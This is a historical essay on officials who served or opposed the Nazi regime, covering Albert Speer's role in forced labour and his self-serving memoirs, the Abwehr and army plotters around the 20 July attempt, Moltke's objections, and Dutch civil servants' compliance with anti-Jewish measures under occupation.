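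Speer conceded much more when Jackson, the American prosecutor, questioned him. According to the transcript in Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer*, he agreed that most of the workers had come against their will and said that he had not objected. He said that until the autumn of 1942 he had even taken some trouble to get as many as possible this way. When Jackson suggested that he had been after manpower and had paid no particular attention to the law, Speer answered, "That is absolutely correct." He also confirmed that in October 1942 he had recommended sending people who shirked work to concentration-camp factories.

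Speer argued that others had already committed all these violations of international law before he took office. This is a weak version of the first premise, that the harm would have happened anyway. Speer kept asking for new workers, and Sauckel had to keep finding them.

Speer did sometimes oppose harsh measures. In 1942 he persuaded Bormann to let Jews continue working in arms factories, which protected them from deportation, and he kept many of them there for several months after Hitler had ordered their removal. When the regime took them away in March 1943, he discussed how to replace them. He also objected to violent round-ups of workers in occupied countries. In testimony published by Harvard Law School, he told the court that he had objected because the round-ups would disrupt production there. Lösener had also used practical arguments but said they concealed a humane purpose, whereas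 Speer said the needs of production were a large part of his actual reason.

Conditions at the V-2 rocket works at Dora, in tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany, were among the worst in the arms industry. Prisoners dug the tunnels and at first slept in them. The SS sent roughly 60,000 people to Dora and its subcamps, and about 20,000 of them died. Speer visited in December 1943, and a week later wrote to congratulate Hans Kammler, the SS general in charge, on building the factory so quickly. He later said that the conditions had appalled him and that he had ordered improvements. Both claims may be true, but after that visit he could not claim to have known about his workforce only from reports.

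Aircraft factories came to use similar methods. In *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze quotes the records of the Fighter Staff, an emergency body that Speer's ministry and the Air Ministry set up in early 1944. Speer attended for the first time on 26 May, after a long illness. Eleven days earlier, trains had begun to take Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz, where the SS gassed most of them and picked out others for work. An official complained that the camp had so far offered only "children, women, and old men with whom very little can be done". Tooze thinks nobody by then could really have doubted what happened to those the factories did not want. Speer was hearing about the selection as a problem of labour supply, though the minutes don't prove what he was thinking.

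### The armaments miracle

Speer's reputation as a brilliant technician rests on an index of arms output, set at 100 when he took office. It stood at 230 in February 1944 and 330 in July, despite the bombing. His ministry called this an armaments miracle, and Allied interrogators largely believed that claim in 1945.

Tooze accepts that the factories produced far more weapons, but not Speer's explanation that he had rationalised production and made industry responsible for running itself. Output had hardly grown in the second half of 1943, and aircraft accounted for two thirds of the sudden increase that followed. Since even a simple fighter took six months to make, much of the credit belonged to the Air Ministry, which in 1943 had obtained about 560,000 extra workers and begun expanding engine production. Speer's officials had rejected the ministry's targets as impossible that autumn, but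 adopted nearly the same ones once they were in charge.

The Fighter Staff did increase aircraft production, but largely by taking steel, labour and factory space from other programmes and imposing a 72-hour week. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that aircraft production had recovered so quickly because he had moved capacity from the tank industry. He also cheated to make July 1944 a record month, by adding the output he expected in the first week of August.

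Other economic historians go further. Scherner and Streb (2016), in *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, revised the figures and found no break in 1942, when Speer took over. They say he and his statisticians created the armament miracle by manipulating statistics. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "Armament Miracle" During World War II*, used auditors' reports on seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. They trace its growth to decisions of 1937 and 1938, when the government introduced fixed-price contracts and told firms to concentrate on fewer types, and to the experience workers gained by building more of the same aircraft.

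If output would have risen without Speer, as this research suggests, he did less to prolong the war than he once boasted, and another minister might have done nearly as much. Even at its peak in 1944, Germany made 34,100 combat aircraft, while Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union made 127,300. But the research also undermines the picture of Speer as an unpolitical expert, because much of what he contributed was propaganda. He toured the country with slides and graphs to persuade people that Germany could still win, and he supplied the script for Hitler's last public speech. He also went well beyond engineering on 12 July 1944, when he asked Hitler to give Goebbels control of mobilising the home front and Himmler, the head of the SS, control of the army's reserves.

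### The demolition order of March 1945

Speer did claim to have restrained Hitler on one occasion. On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies on both sides of the country, Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies that the enemy might use. The decree, reproduced in GHDI's *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*, made the army responsible for destroying military and transport installations and the Gauleiters, the Party's regional leaders, responsible for destroying industry. Few Germans could have survived the following winter without power stations, bridges or food stores.

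Speer had been trying to prevent this for weeks. In testimony published in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, he said he had stopped the manufacture of industrial explosives in February and given food transport priority over arms. In a memorandum dated 15 March, which he gave Hitler three days later, he wrote that Germany would collapse within four to eight weeks and that nobody had the right to destroy what the people needed to live. After the order of 19 March, he drove through the threatened areas and tried to talk commanders and Gauleiters out of obeying it. He had explosives thrown down the mines in the Ruhr, the main coal and steel region, and supplied some plants with submachine guns for defence against demolition squads.

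Speer met Hitler on 29 March. The only accounts of the meeting are his own and a scornful diary entry by Goebbels, who wrote that Speer gave in. Hitler did not withdraw the order, but he let Speer's ministry carry it out. Speer then issued instructions that allowed local authorities to disable factories and bridges without blowing them up. In this case Speer used his post to reduce harm, and he could not have issued those instructions if he had resigned in February.

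Speer had a good deal of help, though. General Heinz Guderian, the army's chief of staff, had joined him in trying to limit the destruction of bridges. A senior official in Bormann's office held back evacuation orders that would have sent millions of people onto the roads, and other state secretaries cooperated. In the Ruhr, the industrialists Albert Vögler and Walter Rohland argued with local commanders over one of the most important bridges. Tooze concludes that what the bombing had left survived because American troops arrived before anyone could destroy it.

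The risk Speer took is hard to judge. He testified that Hitler had just had eight officers shot for failing to destroy a bridge. But he also told the court that his measures to protect the food supply had been neither very difficult nor very dangerous, because after January 1945 "any reasonable measure could be carried out in Germany against the official policy". If so, he and many other people had more freedom to act than the story of a lone minister defying Hitler suggests.

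By then Speer also had little reason to want the factories destroyed. Their owners wanted to keep them, and anyone who expected to face the Allies would benefit from having saved something. The coal and bridges were still just as valuable to the people who needed them, but Speer resisted when he no longer had to choose between saving his factories and supporting Hitler's war.

Speer wanted to save the means of life after the war, but he had not given up on the war and asked soldiers to prolong it. *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) takes its title from a second memorandum, dated 18 March, which came to light decades later. In it, Speer proposed massing every available soldier along the two rivers, and argued that a few weeks of stubborn defence might win the enemy's respect and improve the way the war ended. In his letter to Hitler of 29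 March, he wrote that he would regain the faith to go on working "with the greatest energy" if Hitler would spare the country's foundations. About 1.4 million German soldiers died in the first five months of 1945.

Speer also told the court that in February he had planned to kill Hitler by putting poison gas into the ventilation of Hitler's bunker. A munitions official, Dietrich Stahl, confirmed that Speer had asked him for gas. Speer said he gave up when he found that a new chimney, four metres high, protected the air intake. Stahl's statement is some evidence that Speer considered the idea, but the plan got no further.

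### Twenty years

The International Military Tribunal acquitted Speer of conspiracy and crimes against peace. It held that he had become minister long after the wars began and that, as in Schacht's case, arming Germany was not enough to convict him of these charges. It convicted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity (counts three and four), mainly for his part in the forced labour programme, and sentenced him to 20 years in prison, as USHMM's *Albert Speer* records.

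The judges gave two reasons for leniency. Speer had set up protected factories in occupied countries, which kept many workers at home because Sauckel could not take them to Germany. He had also told Hitler that the war was lost and sabotaged the demolitions at considerable personal risk. Both points were fair on the evidence before the court, though the protected factories worked for the German war economy. Sauckel, who had found the workers that Speer demanded, was hanged, and it is hard to explain the difference between the two men's sentences by what happened to those workers.

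### The memoirs

Speer left Spandau prison in Berlin on 1 October 1966. His memoirs, titled *Inside the Third Reich* in English, came out in 1969. Wolf Jobst Siedler published them, and Joachim Fest, a journalist who later wrote biographies of Hitler and Speer, helped Speer edit them. They sold hundreds of thousands of copies. The newspaper *Die Welt* paid 600,000 marks to print advance extracts from his prison diaries, which were published in 1975. In these books, Speer portrayed himself as a cultivated artist whom Hitler had seduced and who had been too absorbed in his work to ask questions.

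The journalist Gitta Sereny, who interviewed Speer at length, noticed how freely he shaped his story. In *Albert Speer* (1995), she recalls that he wrote that his grandfather had left enough money to educate his sons, but told her there had been none. When she asked about it, he said, "I didn't think it mattered." He also wrote in his memoirs that none of his letters contained any trace of antisemitism. Yet in 1953 he had written to his daughter from prison that he felt no more than the "slight discomfort" that everyone sometimes felt around Jews.

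The first serious challenge to Speer's account concerned a conference in Posen, in occupied Poland, on 6 October 1943. Speer spoke there in the morning. Later that day Himmler told the Gauleiters and other leaders that the SS was killing the Jews, including women and children. In 1971 the historian Erich Goldhagen argued that Speer must have stayed for Himmler's speech, in which Himmler addressed him by name. Speer replied that he had left before it began, and collected statements from people who supported him. But on 23 December 1971 he wrote privately to Hélène Jeanty, the widow of a Belgian resistance fighter, that he had undoubtedly been present when Himmler announced that all Jews would be killed. The letter became public only in 2007.

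The evidence from Speer's years as Berlin's chief planner is stronger than his confession, which one could argue concerned something he no longer remembered clearly. His friend Rudolf Wolters had kept a chronicle of the office, and in the 1960s Wolters retyped it without the passages about evicting Jews from their homes. Speer gave this version to the West German federal archives. When he learned about the cuts, he agreed with Wolters to keep the missing pages hidden. The two men later fell out, and Wolters showed the original to a doctoral student, Matthias Schmidt, who published the evidence in 1982, after Speer's death.

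Trommer describes how Susanne Willems showed in 2002 that from 1938 Speer had helped direct policy against Berlin's Jews, working with the Gestapo, because he wanted their homes for his building plans. Other historians traced his interest in concentration camps that could supply stone and bricks. As minister he approved the enlargement of Auschwitz in 1942 and the building of the extermination camp at Birkenau, for what the documents called a "special task", although he had claimed that he never directly heard the name Auschwitz during the war.

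The evictions damage Speer's claim to have been only a technician more than the Posen speech does. The speech concerns what he knew about other men's crimes, but in Berlin he himself set about evicting Jewish tenants for an aim of his own, which was to get space for his buildings.

Sereny concluded that Speer had known about the murders by 1943 at the latest, but she saw in him a real and painful need to confront the subject, which he kept approaching and then explaining away. In a sworn statement of 1977, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*, he called hatred of the Jews Hitler's "motor and central point", which suggests that he had not simply overlooked it. Trommer thinks Sereny was too close to Speer and left out some of the documents then available.

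Magnus Brechtken's 2017 biography, *Albert Speer: Eine deutsche Karriere*, is much harsher. Brechtken presents Speer as a committed and ambitious Nazi who helped to shape the regime's crimes, then made a second career of lying about them with the help of Siedler and Fest. He also blames the historians and journalists who relied on Speer for answers when they could have checked the archives. Sereny may still be right that Speer suffered from what he knew, but private remorse would not make his public account any truer, and he went on publishing it for the rest of his life.

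## Using an official post to plot: the Abwehr and the army

Speer said he thought of killing Hitler in February 1945, when Germany had all but lost the war. Other officials had begun planning to remove Hitler in 1938, and several kept their posts because the posts gave them what they needed for a plot. Most of them were army officers or worked in the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, which Admiral Wilhelm Canaris ran from 1935.

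### What a post supplied

Abwehr officers had reliable information in a country where the Propaganda Ministry controlled the news. Hans Oster, who headed the service's central department, could learn the dates of planned invasions. The Abwehr could also send almost anyone abroad as an agent. It recruited Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a Protestant pastor whom the Gestapo had forbidden to speak in public. His recruitment kept him out of the army and gave him travel papers. In 1942 he went to Sweden and told Bishop Bell the names of leading conspirators.

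The service also gave its staff some cover. According to Luban, it kept their personnel files itself, so Himmler's security office could not easily investigate them. Its sabotage section held captured British explosives with silent fuses. But the Abwehr had too few troops of its own to seize Berlin, so the plotters always needed army commanders.

Most of the Abwehr's staff simply worked for the German war effort. At Nuremberg, Wilhelm Keitel, the former head of the high command, called it a "nest of conspirators", which Luban considers an exaggeration with a grain of truth. Luban sees reason to believe that Canaris sabotaged the war effort, most dramatically by undermining Hitler's attempt to win Franco's help in capturing Gibraltar. But Abwehr agents and commandos also helped prepare and carry out Germany's invasions.

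### The attempts from 1938 to 1943

Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, had helped build up the army that Hitler meant to use against Czechoslovakia. In the summer of 1938 he wrote several memoranda warning that Britain and France would intervene and that Germany would lose. In July he proposed that the senior generals resign together. A joint resignation might have worked where a single one would not, because Hitler could replace one general much more easily than the whole high command. The army's commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, would not lead the protest. Beck resigned alone in August and agreed to Hitler's request to keep it secret, so his departure had no public effect during the crisis.

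Beck's successor, Franz Halder, shared his fear of the war and went on plotting with Oster. Erwin von Witzleben, who commanded the troops in the Berlin district, was to occupy the government quarter as soon as Hitler ordered the attack. A raiding party would enter the Chancellery and arrest Hitler, though some of its members intended to shoot him. Hitler never gave the order, because on 28 September he agreed to the conference at Munich. This left the plotters without their signal to act and without their argument that he was leading Germany into a disastrous war.

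It is hard to know how close they came. Hürter (2004) points out in *Auf dem Weg zur Militäropposition* that historians know most of the resistance's plots and assassination attempts only from postwar recollections or Gestapo files, which inevitably distort them.

Oster's next effort left more evidence outside Germany. From autumn 1939 he told his friend Gijsbertus Sas, the Dutch military attaché, when Hitler planned to attack in the west. Hitler kept postponing the attack, so each accurate warning looked like a false alarm, and the Dutch commanders stopped believing Sas. On the evening of 9 May 1940 Oster told him the invasion would begin the next morning. Sas telephoned The Hague, but the Dutch made little use of the warning. Oster had accepted that his information might get German soldiers killed, and many other opponents of Hitler would have considered it treason to pass it on.

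Hans von Dohnanyi, a lawyer on Oster's staff, had secretly compiled a record of Nazi crimes while he was Gürtner's assistant at the Justice Ministry. In 1942, with Canaris's support, he helped fourteen people, most of them Jews or of Jewish descent, escape to Switzerland by claiming that they were Abwehr agents. He also arranged foreign currency for them to live on. Investigators looking into currency offences by another Abwehr man found these payments, and on 5 April 1943 the authorities arrested Dohnanyi and his brother-in-law, Bonhoeffer. Oster lost his post.

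The conspiracy therefore lost its best-placed office because of the rescue. A plotter who put the coup first might have refused to take that risk for fourteen people, since a coup could have saved far more. Weizsäcker's judges ruled that an official could not consent to certain deaths because he hoped to overthrow the regime later. Dohnanyi did more than that ruling required, because he endangered the overthrow to save people who would otherwise have died at once.

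By then the most active group was on the staff of Army Group Centre in the Soviet Union, led by Henning von Tresckow, the staff's chief operations officer. He had not always opposed the regime. *Christliche Offiziere im Widerstand* describes him parading happily before Hitler and Hindenburg in March 1933. Before the invasion of the Soviet Union, he had brought several like-minded officers onto the staff, including Rudolf-Christoph von Gersdorff, who handled intelligence, and Fabian von Schlabrendorff, later a witness at Weizsäcker's trial.

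Gersdorff obtained British explosives from the Abwehr, and the group tried twice in March 1943:

- On 13 March Hitler visited the army group at Smolensk. Schlabrendorff gave an officer in his party a parcel that supposedly contained two bottles of liqueur for a friend. The bomb inside did not explode on the flight home, probably because of the cold, and Schlabrendorff had to go and retrieve it.
- On 21 March Gersdorff guided Hitler around an exhibition of captured weapons in Berlin with explosives in his coat and a fuse set for about ten minutes. Hitler hurried out after a few minutes, and Gersdorff defused the bomb in a lavatory.

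Both accounts come mainly from the two men who carried the bombs, and historians have since found that both men misrepresented what they knew in 1941.

### Valkyrie

Killing Hitler would not have been enough, because Himmler or Göring could have taken over. In Berlin in the summer of 1943, Tresckow found the plotters' preparations for a takeover inadequate. The army already had a plan called Valkyrie for mobilising the Replacement Army, the troops training and recovering inside Germany, in an emergency. Tresckow and Claus Schenk Graf von Stauffenberg, a staff officer badly wounded in Tunisia, rewrote the plan. The new orders announced that Hitler was dead and that Party leaders were trying to seize power. Soldiers would arrest the SS and Party leadership, believing they were putting down a coup.

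This was perhaps the best use anyone made of an official post against the regime, because thousands of soldiers could take part without joining the conspiracy. But the orders needed the authority of General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Replacement Army and had not committed himself to the plot, and they would work only while the troops believed Hitler was dead.

In July 1944 Stauffenberg became Fromm's chief of staff and gained access to Hitler's briefings. Tresckow urged him on. *Gewissen gegen Gewalt (1964)* quotes Tresckow as saying, a few days before the attempt, that the assassination had to take place at any cost and that the coup must go ahead even if the assassination failed. By then Tresckow no longer relied on success to justify the attempt.

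On 20 July Stauffenberg brought two packets of explosive to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Someone interrupted him while he was setting the fuses, and he put only one packet in his briefcase. He placed the briefcase near Hitler and left. Another officer apparently moved it behind a heavy table support. The explosion killed four people, but Hitler had only minor injuries.

In Berlin the plotters waited more than three hours before sending the main orders because of conflicting reports. When Fromm refused to join them, they locked him up. A guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer began to seal off the government quarter as instructed. Then Goebbels put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, who ordered him to crush the revolt. Many officers had obeyed Valkyrie because it looked like a lawful order, so they stopped once they knew Hitler was alive. The coup went furthest in Paris, where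 Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, the military commander, had about 1,200 SS and security policemen arrested, then had to release them.

That night Fromm had Stauffenberg and three other officers shot. Beck, the plotters' choice for head of state, tried to shoot himself, and a soldier then killed him. Tresckow killed himself at the front the next day. The People's Court, now under Roland Freisler, sentenced Witzleben, Stülpnagel and many others to death. After investigators found Canaris's diaries, the SS hanged him with Oster and Bonhoeffer at the Flossenbürg concentration camp on 9 April 1945. The SS killed Dohnanyi at about the same time. Around 200 people were executed or killed themselves because of the plot.

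### Moltke's dissenting votes

Helmuth James von Moltke, an international lawyer, took a job in the Abwehr in 1939 and used it to try to make the armed forces obey the laws of war. In his free time he led the Kreisau Circle, a secret group that was named after his family estate and planned how to govern Germany after Hitler.

His letters to his wife, Freya, describe many of his cases. Luban draws on them and on a biography to give a record that includes these results:

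| Date | What Moltke opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1939 | A measure of economic warfare | He lost by 25 votes to 1, then won with his chief's support |
| March 1940 | Probably the shooting of French prisoners | Hitler issued an order that adopted his conclusion |
| April 1941 | A Gestapo plan to assassinate the British ambassador to Switzerland | He headed it off |
| September 1941 | A plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for each German soldier killed | He stopped it |
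| November 1941 | A decree stripping Jews abroad of their German nationality, including those Germany had deported | He delayed it, but the government issued it on 25 November |
| Autumn 1942 | Hitler's order to shoot captured commandos | His superior signed an objection, but the order stood |
| April 1943 | Conscription of Dutch, French and Belgian civilians for labour | He gained them ten days |

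The vote on the November decree, which Lösener's ministry produced, is unusually good evidence about the replacement argument because the other men at the meeting were the sort who might have succeeded Moltke. He wrote that he had opposed 24 men there, and that a colleague who privately thought the measures catastrophic asked him why he had bothered. Few of the 24 were necessarily zealots, but none had objected. The delay lasted less than three weeks, though, so his vote changed little for the people the decree covered.

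The letters also support the third premise, that Moltke had room to reduce harm. He had a famous military name, a sympathetic chief and good intelligence, advantages that most officials lacked. But Luban argues that Moltke also made some of this room by continuing to object after losing a vote and taking the matter to a superior. Moltke noticed that when one man took a stand, a surprising number of others followed.

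Moltke described these victories himself, in letters to his wife, and may have exaggerated them. But he wrote at the time, at great risk and with no court to persuade, and he recorded many defeats. His colleague Wilhelm Wengler also remembered that he often failed. Lösener's memoir has none of these advantages as evidence.

Moltke did not think his work cleared him of responsibility. In October 1941 he complained to Freya that two German commanders in France had gone back to their posts instead of resigning over the killing of hostages, and asked how one was to "bear the burden of complicity". He also described atrocities in Serbia and France and the round-up of Berlin's Jews, and wondered whether knowing of such things and carrying on with his life made him guilty himself. Earlier that month he had called reports of the Red Army's weakness "excellent news". He decided only later in the war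 that Germany should lose as soon as possible. In 1943 he sent the Allies a memorandum that reached President Roosevelt, but an adviser mistook it for a trick.

Moltke also refused to support killing Hitler, because he thought murder was a crime and a new state should not begin with one. He wanted the Nazis to bear responsibility for the disaster to the end. He may have wavered, since one general remembered him saying at another time that they had no choice but to kill Hitler. His objection to assassination is honourable, but waiting for defeat meant leaving the regime's victims to their killers, and Moltke knew a great deal about the killings.

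The Gestapo arrested Moltke in January 1944 for warning someone about an informer, so he was already in prison at the time of the July plot. The investigation of the plot exposed the Kreisau Circle. Freisler asked Moltke at his trial whether he took his orders "from the Beyond or from Adolf Hitler", and sentenced him to death on 11 January 1945. The regime executed him on 23 January.

### The price of cover

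Moltke left a record of what he opposed, but Army Group Centre's files contain reports of mass murder that the future plotters initialled. The SS unit Einsatzgruppe B, commanded by Arthur Nebe, a senior police officer with links to the opposition, was killing Jews and Communist officials behind the army group's front. Gersdorff wrote after the war that Nebe had deceived the staff, and that they learned the truth only when an SS detachment and local militia murdered over 7,000 Jews at Borisov on 20–21 October 1941. He said this removed their last hesitation about acting against Hitler. Schlabrendorff told much the same story, and historians of the resistance largely believed both men.

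In the 1990s the historian Christian Gerlach compared this story with the military files. He found reports from Einsatzgruppe B that Tresckow and Gersdorff had initialled in the summer of 1941, and concluded that they had known about the killings from the start and tacitly agreed to them. He also held some of the plotters partly responsible for other crimes. Gersdorff had supervised the army's secret field police, and from August 1942 to August 1943 Tresckow was responsible for operations against partisans in which German forces killed thousands of uninvolved civilians.

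Hürter then found a franker report, covering about a week in July 1941. According to the report, the SS had tried to provoke pogroms and had shot 408 Jews in Vilnius after an attack on a police station in which nobody was hurt. In a camp at Minsk, the SS was continually killing Jewish men it did not need for urgent work. Tresckow initialled the report on 20 July 1941, three years to the day before Stauffenberg's bomb. Gersdorff wrote the numbers of dead in the margin and added them up to 1,330.

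Gerhard Ringshausen questioned how much initials on a report prove. Weizsäcker had raised a similar doubt at his trial about the brown pencil marks. The doubt is reasonable for a busy staff officer, but Gersdorff can hardly have added up the dead without reading the report. On 14 August he also forwarded extracts from another of Nebe's reports to the armies under the army group's command. He asked them to take appropriate measures where their troops were involved, and he left in a section on killing Communists and Jews. In 1959 he told prosecutors that the shootings Nebe reported had seemed understandable in wartime, partly because he thought Jews were more often criminals than other Russians were.

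Hürter thinks these men wanted a quick victory in the summer of 1941 and put their doubts aside. In his view, they turned towards active opposition after Hitler delayed the advance on Moscow that August, and moral revulsion became important only when the SS began killing all Jews, including women and children. An entry in Ulrich von Hassell's diary supports this order of events. When Schlabrendorff came to Berlin in the autumn to sound out other opponents, Hassell recorded a question about whether Britain would make peace with a new government but did not mention the murders. The omission is weak evidence, but Hassell did write about the murders a month later.

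Gersdorff protested after Borisov. He had a witness's report copied, asked for an investigation and informed the high command. In December he wrote in the army group's official war diary that almost all officers at the front rejected the shootings. This took some courage, and it shows that a staff officer could object, though Gersdorff had not done so in July.

Gerlach's findings provoked angry replies. In 1996 Marion Dönhoff and Richard von Weizsäcker, who had both defended Ernst von Weizsäcker, wrote an article in *Die Zeit* against the self-righteousness of people born later. HLZ, the civic-education agency of the state of Hesse, called it absurd to portray the plotters as accomplices. Other critics made narrower points. Winfried Heinemann objected that official files alone are as misleading as memoirs, and argued that overthrowing a criminal government mattered more than keeping one's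 own hands clean. Klaus Jochen Arnold added that some operations against partisans had a real military purpose.

In January 2006 Hermann Graml, a historian of the resistance, went further and defended the memoirs themselves. He conceded that the survivors might have improved their stories a little, but he trusted them on the main points and distrusted soldiers' wartime papers. He also cited a corps commander's order as evidence that the army group had kept to the laws of war. In *Alte und neue Geschichtsbilder von Widerstand und Ostkrieg*, Hürter and Römer (2006) answered that the same order told troops to shoot Communist commissars and partisans. They called Gersdorff's account of what he had known false. Their argument about knowledge is the stronger one, because a document initialled in July 1941 must outweigh a memory of having learned the truth in October. What Tresckow thought when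 he initialled it remains unknown.

Heinemann's defence depends on when an officer began to plot. If Tresckow had refused to direct operations against partisans in 1942 or 1943, he would probably have lost the post that brought him within reach of Hitler, so one can at least argue that the plot required him to stay. But if Hürter is right that no such plot yet existed in July 1941, the officers were not protecting one when they kept silent about Nebe's reports, and they cannot justify that silence by a conspiracy they joined later.

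Some of them judged themselves more harshly than their defenders did. Hellmuth Stieff, another staff officer on the Eastern Front, wrote to his wife in December 1941 that he now ordered the shooting of commissars and partisans without a second thought. In January he told her that they had all taken on so much guilt that he saw the army's defeats as just punishment. Hürter quotes both letters. The regime hanged Stieff for his part in the July plot.

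### Telling plotters from claimants

Three things distinguish these men from officials who merely said after the war that they had been opponents. Other people recorded some of their acts at the time, or witnessed them from outside the group. They risked their lives, and most of the leaders lost them. They also had a plan to end the regime, so they did not intend to serve it indefinitely. Weizsäcker, who claimed to belong to their circle, could produce foreign witnesses to his warnings, but he took less risk and had no comparable role in a coup. Schlegelberger and Lösener had no such plan while in office. Moltke did not himself plan to overthrow Hitler, but his letters and his execution leave little doubt about his opposition.

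These tests show whether a man really opposed the regime, but they don't measure how much harm he did while serving it. Stülpnagel, who arrested the SS in Paris, had commanded an army in Ukraine in September 1941. His headquarters told its troops not to shrink from harshness towards civilians, and listed Jews "of both sexes and every age" among suspicious people. Nebe is the most extreme case. He helped the conspirators, and the regime executed him for it in March 1945, but by the end of September 1941 his unit had reported killing 30,094 people. Schlabrendorff nevertheless wrote after the war that Nebe had kept SS terror in the area to a minimum.

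## Civil services under German occupation: the Netherlands, Denmark and Vichy France

Unlike Moltke and Tresckow, civil servants in the countries that Germany conquered in 1940 had to decide whether to work for a foreign government. They had a better case for staying than most German officials did. They argued that if they kept running the police, the food supply and the labour exchanges, they could protect the population by delaying harsh orders, appealing to national law and keeping local Nazis out of office. If they left, they said, Germany would govern directly, as it did in Poland.

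Germany wanted local officials to stay in office, which weakens their claim that they restrained the occupiers by staying. The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller compare the Netherlands, Belgium and France in EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*. They explain that Germany had too few people and too little money to administer western Europe by itself, so it supervised the ministries and left daily business to local officials. This gave the officials some bargaining power, but their work also freed Germans for other tasks. Whether their people gained depended on what the officials asked for in return.

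The persecution of the Jews is the hardest test of the claim, because the results differed so much:

| Country | Who governed under the Germans | Jews in the country | Killed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Secretaries-general, under a Nazi civilian commissioner | 140,000 | about 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | Secretaries-general, under a German military administration | 66,000 | more than 25,000 | 38% |
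| France | A French government at Vichy, with German troops in the north and west until November 1942 and then throughout | 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% |
| Denmark | The elected government until August 1943, then the heads of the ministries | about 7,800 | about 120 | 1.5% |

The numbers for the first three countries come from the Anne Frank House, the museum in Amsterdam. Those for Denmark are common estimates.

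### Instructions to stay

The Dutch queen and cabinet fled to London in May 1940 and left the secretaries-general, the senior permanent officials, in charge of the ministries. Karel Frederiks ran the Interior Ministry and Max Hirschfeld ran Economic Affairs. Hitler appointed Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi, as commissioner over them. The SS and the Nazi Party had far more influence in his administration than in the German military administration in Belgium.

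*De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering* (Bakker, 2020) describes secret instructions that the Dutch cabinet approved in May 1937 for officials to follow in case of invasion. Article 1 told officials to remain at their posts in the interest of the population, unless staying would benefit the enemy much more than the population. Article 20 forbade deportations on any considerable scale. Many officials later said that the instructions were vague and had not foreseen measures against Jews. Bakker replies that the instructions covered all Dutch citizens, including Jews.

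He is right about the text, but it left each official to judge when the enemy was gaining more than the public. Most administrators first read it after the surrender, and officials remembered the order to stay much better than the exception.

Dutch officials also argued that if they left, worse people would replace them. An account in NL Times (2023) describes several dozen German supervisors in each ministry, who had to initial everything that went out. Many of the supervisors were competent professionals who liked their Dutch colleagues, and together the two groups kept out "pushy and incompetent" members of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. That was a real achievement, but it suited the Germans, who also wanted the ministries to run smoothly.

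### The declaration of October 1940

On 28 August 1940 Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, ordered the secretaries-general not to appoint or promote anyone of Jewish descent. *Ondergang* (Presser, 1965), a history of the destruction of the Dutch Jews, traces their response through the minutes of their meetings. On 30 August they decided to tell Wimmer that they would comply, though reluctantly. On 4 September they noticed that they had forgotten to mention the constitution, which opened public office to every Dutch citizen, and concluded that they could not cooperate with the order "in this form".

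This objection lasted less than a month. On 10 September the head of a section in Frederiks's ministry wrote to a German official that he had consulted the Nuremberg Laws and suggested following their definition of a Jew. On 30 September Frederiks sent out the circular translated in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies*. It barred anyone with even one Jewish grandparent from appointment or promotion, as Wimmer had demanded.

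In October everyone in government service received two forms, one for "Aryans" and one for Jews. *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* (Bakker, 2020) reports that fewer than ten of more than 200,000 officials refused to sign. The returned forms identified 2,535 Jews, according to DBNL's *Ariërverklaring overheidspersoneel*.

On 4 November Wimmer ordered the secretaries-general to remove Jewish officials. After arguing about the wording at two meetings, they agreed to write that these officials were "provisionally" relieved of their duties, but they dropped "provisionally" three days later. Nine secretaries-general then signed a protest saying they would still carry out the order because it was a temporary measure to preserve public order. Presser points out that they had doubts about this themselves.

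The Germans seem to have cared about appearances at this stage. They held a press conference to deny that the dismissals were permanent, and conceded that permanent removal would have exceeded an occupier's legal powers. So the secretaries-general probably had some room for manoeuvre in the autumn of 1940, and they used it to choose the wording.

Individuals had understandable reasons to sign. A Finance Ministry official recalled a Jewish colleague begging him to do so, because refusing would only make things harder for the Jews. At Leiden University, the professors who wanted to refuse agreed to hold out if at least 25 of them remained. Only 18 did, so they signed too. A note from the time records a complaint that nobody in authority had told people not to sign. The secretaries-general were best placed to give that instruction, and on this point they bear more responsibility than the clerks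 and teachers who filled in the forms.

### Lentz and the register

Jacob Lentz ran the national inspectorate of population registers. Before the war, he and his superior, Methorst, wrote proudly about their work in *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936), which explained to German statisticians how the Dutch kept a card on every resident. Methorst wanted the system to follow each person "from cradle to grave" and simplify local administration, according to Seltzer and Anderson's *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001).

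On 10 January 1941 Seyss-Inquart ordered everyone of full or partial Jewish descent to register. Each person filled in a questionnaire at the town hall, paid one guilder and received a receipt, and the municipality sent the form to Lentz. EHRI's *Rijksinspectie van de Bevolkingsregisters* notes that refusal could bring five years in prison and that nearly all Jews complied. By 27 August Lentz's office had recorded 160,820 people. A report reproduced by Lernen aus der Geschichte divides them into 140,552 Jews, 14,549 half-Jews and 5,719 quarter-Jews.

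Lentz also designed the identity card that every resident aged 15 or over had to have from April 1941. It had a photograph, a fingerprint, ink that disappeared under a quartz lamp and lettering that dissolved in acetone. DBNL's *Persoonsbewijs in Nederland ingevoerd* says that German experts thought it considerably harder to forge than their own. Officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews. The police could check whether a card was genuine against a duplicate record in The Hague. Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers* says that the government in London was slow to recognise the danger. British aircraft bombed the building that held the duplicates in April 1944, after most of the victims had been deported.

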